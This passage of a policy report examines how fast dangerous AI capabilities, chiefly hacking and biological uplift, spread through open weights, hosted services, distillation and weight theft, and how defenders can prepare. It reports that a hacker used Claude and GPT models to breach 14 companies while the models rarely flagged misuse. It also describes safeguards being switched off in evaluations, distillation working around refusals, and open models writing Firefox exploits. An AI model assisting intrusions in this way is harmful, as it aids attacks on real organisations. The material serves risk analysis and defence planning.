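| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | about 5 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, several leading models on release | General ability | about 2 to 6 months |
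| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | Various abilities | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to test. Models may do better on published questions than on private ones because developers can train on the published ones, deliberately or by accident. Attackers face unfamiliar systems, so the longer lag on private benchmarks may be a better guide to the risk of misuse. The lag can also differ between hacking and general ability. Kimi K3, for example, was much closer to the frontier in general ability than in writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

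The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag since a capability first appeared would be longer than his figures. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

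How far Kimi K3 lagged depends on how reliably a model must succeed. If one success is enough, it was about three months behind on the 32-step network. But on average it completed only 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. One success may be enough for an attacker if attempts are cheap and failures have no consequences. Against a company with alert defenders, though, a failed attempt could give the attacker away.

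Finally, AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, so their tests compare what the models can do rather than what they will do for an ordinary user. The open-weight model may be the first to offer the capability to someone who cannot get around those safeguards.

### Whether a leap at the frontier lengthens the lag

When AISI published its July estimate, it cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had kept following the old trend with a lag of about five months, they would have needed roughly a year to match Mythos Preview.

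They seem to have needed about half that. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, and has argued for restrictions on such models. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers much of the alarm about open-weight models exaggerated, also judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos. The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks also support this, and AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held".

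So a leap can greatly widen the gap in ability between the leader and its followers for a few months without making the followers take much longer to catch up. This may be because followers benefit from knowing that something is possible, or because they learn from the leader's outputs. But a single case is weak evidence for a general pattern.

Measured lags are also biased toward shorter ones. A lag can be measured only once an open-weight model has caught up, so the capabilities that take longest to reproduce are the last to enter the figures. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 compromised Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, although two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already done so. The lag for that capability is still growing. Britain's National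 Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

### Misuse of a hosted service

How soon a malicious actor gets a capability depends on the fastest route open to them. For many people, that route is to use a closed model through its developer's service, where the capability is available on the day the service opens. Anyone who can pay and open an account can try it without special hardware.

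The developer's safeguards make it harder for malicious actors to use a capability, and the developer can also limit who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. While such a restriction holds, outsiders have to get the capability some other way.

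In June 2026, the security researchers at OALABS published a case that shows how much an ordinary service can help a weak attacker. According to Uren, a single hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. OALABS obtained a copy of his working files from a server he had taken over. He had carelessly edited his CV on that server, revealing his full name and education. Many of his instructions were vague, but Claude identified exposed services, wrote code to exploit them and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

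Uren does not conclude that safeguards are useless. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and these testers make requests that look much like a criminal's. A developer cannot tell the two apart without knowing more about the user, and a rule strict enough to stop every criminal would also stop the testers.

The case is evidence that AI can help someone with little skill do more, although nobody knows what he would have achieved without it. The case may not be typical of criminals who use hosted models. OALABS could reconstruct what he did because he was careless, and more careful attackers are harder to study. A state could use the same services, but that would leave a record of its plans with a foreign company, so it has a reason to prefer a model it can run itself.

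### Open weights

The most capable open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer, so a lone user has to rent servers or accept a smaller, less capable model. Running a model also takes some technical skill. These are minor obstacles for a criminal group with technical staff and trivial ones for a state.

Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests, and that each successful attack on a simulated network cost about $42. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper than the closed models they match. In its July tests, AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

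Uren thinks the hacker in the OALABS case could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* showed that GLM-5.3 could attempt harder tasks. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for the Firefox browser before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. But Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to put the exploit on a website and get people to visit.

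Defenders download these models too. Hugging Face used some to help fend off the July attack by OpenAI's models, as The Decoder mentions.

This route depends mainly on the decision to publish weights, which only a few developers make for models near the frontier. On the index that Raschka used, the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese and about three months behind, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights before then, the lag would have been about six months. An American ban on publishing weights would not have directly changed it.

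### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model without access to its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The copy is imperfect, but the developer avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

Distillation is mainly a route for companies and states, because it requires a capable model of one's own, a lot of computing power and large-scale access to the stronger model. Lone criminals benefit indirectly if a company distils a closed model and then publishes its own model's weights, which makes whatever it copied available to everyone.

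OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and a developer can look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Safeguards may also limit what a distiller can copy. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so answers collected from Fable would contain plenty of general programming but little about exploits.

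Blocked answers are a plausible explanation for Kimi K3's results, but the results could also have come from Moonshot concentrating on ordinary programming because its customers wanted it. Any delay from blocked answers was short, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks a few months later.

Kratsios's accusation comes from one side of a commercial and military rivalry, and it does not settle how much distillation matters. Blocking distillation would lengthen Chinese developers' lag considerably if they owe most of their progress to it, but they would still be close behind if it helps them only a little.

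### Theft of weights

Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves of a model's weights, because breaking into a leading AI company takes skill and resources. The thief also needs enough hardware to run the model. Lone individuals are the least likely to succeed, unless they work for the company.

Theft could be faster than any other route, even the hosted service, because someone who gets into the developer's network could copy a model before its release. They could also copy a model that the developer has decided never to release. Holding back a dangerous model therefore gives thieves more reason to steal it, and a company that restricts access without improving its security protects the public less than it appears to.

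Pilz and colleagues describe theft as a risk but cite no example. A lack of known cases would not be very reassuring, because a state that had stolen a frontier model would want to keep the theft secret so that it could keep using the model and steal the next one. Secrecy would also limit the spread, since a spy agency has little reason to share a stolen model with criminals. If the thief published the weights or lost control of them, the model would be available to everyone.

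The lag measurements are all based on public releases, so they would miss a secret theft. A state could have a stolen capability for months before it became available to the public.

### Training a model from scratch

Someone who can't get a capability from anyone else can still try to build it, but only states and large companies can build a model near the frontier. Besides money, the developer needs a great many advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to keep from China, as well as engineers who know how to use them together and training methods that rivals no longer publish.

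Chinese companies have shown that a determined follower can stay fairly close to the leader. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been an average of 7 months behind, with a range of 4 to 14. It is hard to know how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from independent training. Some of them may have distilled American models, and Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. Without either kind of help, the delay might have been longer.

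Criminals and terrorists currently have little reason to train a general model themselves. In the worked example, a group with $1 million would have to wait at least two years to reproduce a $100 million model. Judging by recent releases, someone would have published the weights of an equivalent model within a year. Training their own model would become important to such groups only if developers stopped publishing weights and the other routes were hard to use, and even then they would get the capability late.

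Biology may be an exception. Pilz and colleagues point out that some dangerous capabilities could first appear in specialised models that need little computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as many operations to train as GPT-3, a language model from the same period. Such models are useful in medicine, but some could also help a person design a biological weapon. A university laboratory or a small company could afford to train one, so the first developer of such a capability might not be a large AI company and might have nobody responsible for checking for dangers before the model is published.

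## When access leads to serious harm, and what defence can do first

After someone downloads a model with a dangerous capability, three more things have to happen before it leads to serious harm. The model has to give its user uplift, meaning help beyond what a search engine and a textbook would offer, the user has to attempt an attack, and the attack has to succeed against whatever defences it meets. People often treat evidence about one of these steps as evidence about the next. A model's high score on a virology test is evidence of capability, but it does not measure how many users would try to make a pathogen or how many would succeed.

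A simple calculation keeps the steps apart:

successful attacks per year = people with access × share who attempt an attack each year × share of attempts that succeed

To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10 million people have access, one in a million attempts an attack each year, and 1% of attempts succeed, there are 10 attempts a year and, on average, one successful attack a decade. If the success rate rises to 10%, the average is one successful attack a year.

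Because the factors multiply, a tenfold cut in any of them has the same calculated effect. In practice, cutting the number of users from 10 million to 1 million reduces attacks tenfold only if the restriction keeps out would-be attackers as effectively as everyone else, and they may try harder than most to get round it. Screening that identifies would-be attackers could reduce attacks much more than tenfold. The calculation also leaves out how much harm each attack does. One success per decade would be far worse if it caused a pandemic than if it were a break-in at a small company.

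### Trials of biological uplift

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest public trial to date of AI help in a real biology laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the developers' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

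The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices, though many people read the result that way. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish. So few finished in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help, but a fivefold improvement looks unlikely. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, more people got through in the AI group than in the internet group. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

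Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks to see where they had gone wrong. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method at a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, so bad advice caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people lacking them.

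AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems this way, some for up to 13 hours. They were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were adding mistakes.

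British government tests also found a large effect. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 54% of the AI group would have done so, which is less than three times as many. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that, in AISI's internal studies, novices with AI could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding seems to conflict with the Active Site result, but AISI has published too little about those studies for outsiders to tell why.

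A protocol is only one part of an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study of whole attack plans. In it, 527 people with little training played attackers in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and wrote plans that ran from getting materials to avoiding the police. Some participants had an unreleased frontier model, while others had only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

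Gupta and colleagues count uplift as "material" only if the improvement is statistically significant, equals at least 10% of the grading scale, and appears both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. After further training and an update to its content filter, the model no longer exceeded the limits. This strict rule guards against false alarms but can miss smaller effects. Because nobody carried out the plans, the grades are experts' guesses about what would have happened.

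AI has helped novices most with tasks that resemble answering questions and least with tasks that need manual work and equipment. The gap may be closing, because newer models give more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models used in the laboratory trial.

These trials compare AI with the internet, which is the right comparison for judging what AI as a whole has changed. A company deciding whether to release one more model may want to know how much it adds to the models people can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3 would in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. A weakness of comparing new models with existing ones is that every developer after the first can say its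 model adds little, even if each release is slightly more helpful than the one before and the total increase is large.

Even a large uplift might not raise the risk of an outbreak proportionally, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, avoid detection and release the pathogen. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. But forecasters had wrongly expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the original trial, so their forecasts on this subject are not very reliable.

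### Who gains most, and who would try

Novices are the easiest people to recruit for a trial, but they may not be the most dangerous users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of user. Lone attackers get information and troubleshooting help from AI but still struggle with the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, can bypass checks that would stop a stranger. States gain little relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement to a state programme could matter more than a large improvement in a novice's abilities.

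Suppose 10 novices and one trained biologist attempt an attack each year. If AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed, raising their chances from 0.01% to 0.1%, it adds fewer than 0.01 successful attacks a year. If it doubles the biologist's chances, from 10% to 20%, it adds 0.1. A trial that tested only novices would miss the biologist's improvement, even though it leads to more successful attacks. The worrying cases that Anthropic has described also involved trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five in which scientists used Claude for biological research that might have supported weapons development.

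AI may also increase the number of people who attempt serious harm. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, writes that for most of history people had to become skilled before they could do difficult things. Many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, yet few of them turn to murder or terrorism. He thinks this is because the long process of learning the skill "also instills a moral and ethical code". Computers began to separate ability from skill when "script kiddies" started using attack programs written by other hackers, and AI is separating them much faster. If he is right, the share of capable people who would do harm will rise as more untrained people become capable.

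Training might instead filter out violent people, because someone with violent impulses is unlikely to get through ten years of study and supervision. AI lets people skip the training either way, so which explanation is correct matters little for the question of access. The restraint was never complete, though. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had trained chemists and a heart surgeon among its members.

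Claims about who will attempt an attack are difficult to test before one happens. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues (Belfer Center, October 2026), examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an event. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may occur. Investigators could compare these predictions with the facts of a real attack, which they could not do with the claim that an attack will happen sooner or later.

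### The cyber record

A trial of AI help with hacking gave results similar to those from biology. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people into groups with and without AI and asked them to carry out three complete attacks on computer systems. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. AI helped novices mainly at the start, by giving them basic skills and perhaps the motivation to continue, so it may increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate. The models' refusals slowed people down.

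That trial ended in January 2026. By April, Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network on its own, so the user's skill now matters much less.

Real attacks are a better guide to harm than trials, and there is a long record of which software flaws attackers use. A newly found security flaw usually receives a number in a public catalogue. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the catalogue had grown by more than 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) had reported a specialist forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year, which was itself well above the original forecast.

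Attackers have used very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of use in real attacks first appeared between January and June. That equals 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had used 14.

The low percentage of flaws that attackers use is only reassuring if the total number of flaws is not growing. At 1.4%, attackers would use 700 flaws out of 50,000, but 1,400 out of 100,000. The absolute number is therefore more informative, and it hardly changed in the first half of 2026. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which VulnCheck describes as in line with 2024 and 2025. This is good evidence that a large increase in newly discovered flaws does not automatically cause a large increase in attacks. Criminals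 may already have had more flaws than they could use, and they still need victims who will pay.

The figures are limited evidence about the future. They include only attacks that somebody noticed, and one flaw can expose thousands of victims. More importantly, the detailed figures stop in June 2026, so they cover only a period when developers still controlled access to the best hacking models. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview, came out later that year.

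### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A future technology could let a handful of willing people cause a catastrophe, so a reassuring record does not prove safety. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody can uninvent a technology.

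Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large industrial plants can produce. Before physicists worked out the details, they had no guarantee that this would be so. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but the few who did would be enough to destroy cities.

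He calls those few the "apocalyptic residual", people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. They are one part of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves this condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or halving the world's economic output for more than a decade.

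In the earlier calculation, easy nukes would mean that eight billion people have access and nearly every attempt succeeds. If one person in a million tried each year, there would be about 8,000 explosions a year. Making people a hundred times less likely to try would still leave 80, so good character alone could not keep such a world safe.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. That claim is hard to reject, but it gives no reason to think that AI is a black ball. The thought experiment rules out defence and supply controls by assumption, whereas real attackers have to obtain materials, acquire skills and get past defences. In the Active Site trial, 144 of 153 people failed to complete the core tasks in a fully equipped laboratory with unlimited attempts. The hypothesis is more useful as a warning about where the trend might lead, since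 AI could lower each of those barriers in turn.

Bostrom's remedies also have serious drawbacks. One is preventive policing effective enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act, which would probably require watching everyone all the time. He recognises that a government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny. Toner objects that some people concerned with AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer, and she urges those who only want to delay the spread of capabilities not to imply that such surveillance is the answer.

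### The offence-defence balance

Whether a widely available capability leads to disaster depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack something compared with protecting it. AI can improve both attack and defence, but it may help one more than the other. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that in cases such as software flaws, attackers benefit at first as both sides invest more, and defenders benefit later.

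To see why, suppose a program has 20 serious flaws. Attackers and defenders have equally good AI, so each side has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, independently of the other, and defenders repair every flaw they find before anyone can use it. Attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^20.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a way in |
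|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Defenders are worst off when both sides have mediocre tools. Attackers need only one flaw, so they do well when each side finds some flaws and misses others. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, there are few that the defenders have missed.

Software suits defenders in other ways. A company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects every copy of the program that receives it. But the model leaves out the delay before repairs and the new flaws people add when they write more code. Some devices, such as old hospital equipment, may never get a repair.

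Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because protection can't be sent out like a software update. A vaccine against a new pathogen must be designed, tested, manufactured and then given to millions of people. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Better AI might speed up the design, but it would help less with clinical trials and manufacturing. So even if defenders had the same model as the attacker, a contagious virus could spread for months before a vaccine was available.

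Defenders have an advantage in biology that they lack in software, because a biological attacker needs physical materials and the companies that sell them can check orders and customers, while a hacker needs only a computer. Masks, air filtration and disease monitoring also help against many pathogens, including ones nobody has identified, so a country can prepare these defences before it knows what an attacker will choose.

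### Preparing before a capability spreads

The time for such preparation, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer, starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. It can therefore be longer than the lag before open-weight models catch up, which for hacking has recently been four to seven months. If forecasters saw a capability coming a year before any model had it, and open-weight models then took five months to match it, defenders would have 17 months to prepare.

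The buffer can therefore be lengthened by starting it earlier or ending it later. Besides delaying wide release, Toner wants better forecasting of capabilities, for instance through uplift trials. She argued that the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having it.

Most of the defences on her list do not depend on AI. They include helping power and water operators overhaul their security, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

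She also admits that the strategy may fail. The buffer could be too short, especially if several threats arrive together. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She does not think the approach would help much against loss of control, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than people.

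*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) offers a way to decide how to use that time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm a given capability causes once it has spread to a given extent. A measure can *avoid* a harmful use, *defend* against it so that it does no damage, or *remedy* the damage afterwards. The paper describes adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society assesses a risk, works out a response and puts it into practice.

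In an AI-assisted ransomware attack, for example, criminals might lock a hospital's files and demand money. Police action and limits on ransom payments make the crime less attractive (avoidance), repaired software keeps the criminals out (defence), and offline backups let the hospital keep treating patients if they get in (remedy). If each of the three independently halved the expected harm, together they would cut it by seven-eighths, so none would need to be very effective on its own. Remedy can do less against a pandemic because deaths can't be reversed, so far more depends on avoidance and defence.

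### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use the adaptation buffer through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Some of the large companies involved moved quickly. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which are used in other companies' products.

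Finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to the software's maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. By November, roughly two months later, confirmed fixes had risen by 15 to 217, while reports without a confirmed fix had more than doubled to 4,866, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

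Human work limited how quickly flaws were fixed. Someone has to check that each finding is real, and Anthropic says this human review limits how many flaws it can report. The maintainer, often a volunteer on open-source projects, then has to write and test a fix, and users have to install it. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 has turned such fixes into working attacks on Firefox.

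Anthropic's ledger probably understates the project's success. Anthropic updated it only in occasional batches, and it showed 202 repairs when the company's own dashboard showed 421. Garrity suspects careless record-keeping. Some findings were also not urgent. Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some findings may not have been security flaws.

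The timing is still worrying. Open-weight models took about five months to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. In that time, maintainers fixed between 202 and 421 of the reported flaws, about 40 to 85 a month. At those rates, fixing the 4,866 flaws that were waiting in November would take five to ten years. The rate will surely change, and AI may soon write and test more of the repairs, but the rate would have to increase many times over to clear that backlog in the few months before open-weight models catch up.

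The head start still helped, because a flaw that a large company repaired in May was no longer there for a criminal to find in September. But it mainly helped organisations with security staff, and did much less for volunteer projects and the hospitals or small firms that depend on them. Since defenders without enough staff will use only part of the extra time, paying more people to check and repair flaws might do as much good as another few months of restricted access.

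### The balance-of-power argument

Some people think everyone should get access at once, instead of selected defenders getting a head start. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to cause new kinds of harm, and he proposed wide access "so that larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". If everyone has models of a similar generation, he argued, governments and big institutions can use their far greater computing power to stop criminals. His example was Meta's own social networks, where the company's AI catches people who use weaker systems. He also doubted that closing models would keep them from hostile states, which are good at stealing them.

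The argument for wide access has support from cybersecurity. Glasswing helped a limited group of defenders, and everyone else had to wait. A closed model may refuse to help a legitimate tester, as half of the AI users found in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues. Its developer or a government can also cut off access. Wide access also makes it harder for one company or state to dominate the rest, a danger that controls on access can make worse.

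But more computing power helps only where it can stop the attack. Meta can delete a fake account within seconds because it owns the network. Computing power cannot recall a virus that is already spreading between people, and in Bostrom's world of easy nukes, giving everyone the same device would make matters worse. The argument is therefore strongest for fraud and hacking and weakest for pathogens.

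It also assumes that the large actors are the ones under attack, or that they will protect everyone else. A rural hospital may have less computing power than the gang attacking it. Even well-equipped defenders need time to use a model to repair their systems. If both sides receive the model on the same day, the attacker can start with a single target while the defender still has thousands of flaws to check.

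Zuckerberg has since become more cautious. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. A developer could keep many of the benefits he described by giving a new model to a broad range of defenders first and publishing the weights some months later. If the main risk is hacking, how long the developer should wait depends on how quickly those defenders can fix the vulnerabilities. But a model that would help someone start a pandemic may never be safe to publish.

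## The argument for not developing AI

If a model that could help someone start a pandemic is never safe to publish, and thieves might steal it from a developer that keeps it private, the safest course may be not to build it. The best-known version of this argument, Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), is older than modern language models. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged humanity to give up some technologies before anyone had developed them, which he called "relinquishment".

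### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) and nanotechnology, which means engineering matter at the scale of atoms. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Individuals and small groups could then cause destruction on a scale previously possible only for states. Unlike bombs, some of the products, such as engineered viruses, might also copy themselves.

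Joy saw no way to contain knowledge of dangerous technologies, because anyone can copy an idea, whereas uranium has to be mined. He also doubted that defences would work. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, which would destroy dangerous self-copying machines. Joy replied that this system might malfunction and attack living things. He thought that shields against the other technologies would come too late or be at least as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the only realistic choice was to limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

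Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the United States realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create, but that terrorists and rogue states could then easily copy them. AI is similar, since the first developer pays for the training and a copier needs only the weights. Joy was not against all genetic engineering, and thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing. But he did not say which AI research to give up and which to keep.

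### Replies from Kurzweil and More

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the dangers were real. He disagreed about how much to give up, asking, "At what level are we to relinquish technology?" He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. He also thought giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, was unworkable because many separate projects were pursuing it for different purposes. A ban, he argued, would push the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

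Kurzweil did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a design that makes self-copying machines fetch their instructions from a secure central server. That design is more like a closed AI model than abstention, since the technology exists and its owner controls access.

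The philosopher Max More was harsher in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero" and thought partial relinquishment worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave powerful tools to hateful ones. Even Kurzweil's narrow limits would bind only those willing to follow them. More concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster, along with defences against them. He also objected that relinquishment would abandon billions of people to diseases that the same technologies might cure.

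More added that he would not necessarily favour relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress more than mere survival. Evidence about risk could not settle that part of his dispute with Joy. But his practical objection to relinquishment does not depend on this value judgment, and many people who put survival first share the objection.

The worry about driving work underground applies less to frontier AI than to the fields Kurzweil had in mind. A small hidden laboratory might do genetic research, but training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of chips. The worry will become more serious if training costs keep falling.

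### How much to give up

Kurzweil's question applies directly to AI. People could abstain from all AI, from general-purpose systems beyond a stated level, or only from particular capabilities.

Hardly anyone prominent argues for giving up all AI. Doing so would mean losing spam filters and programs that read medical scans, which are of little use to terrorists.

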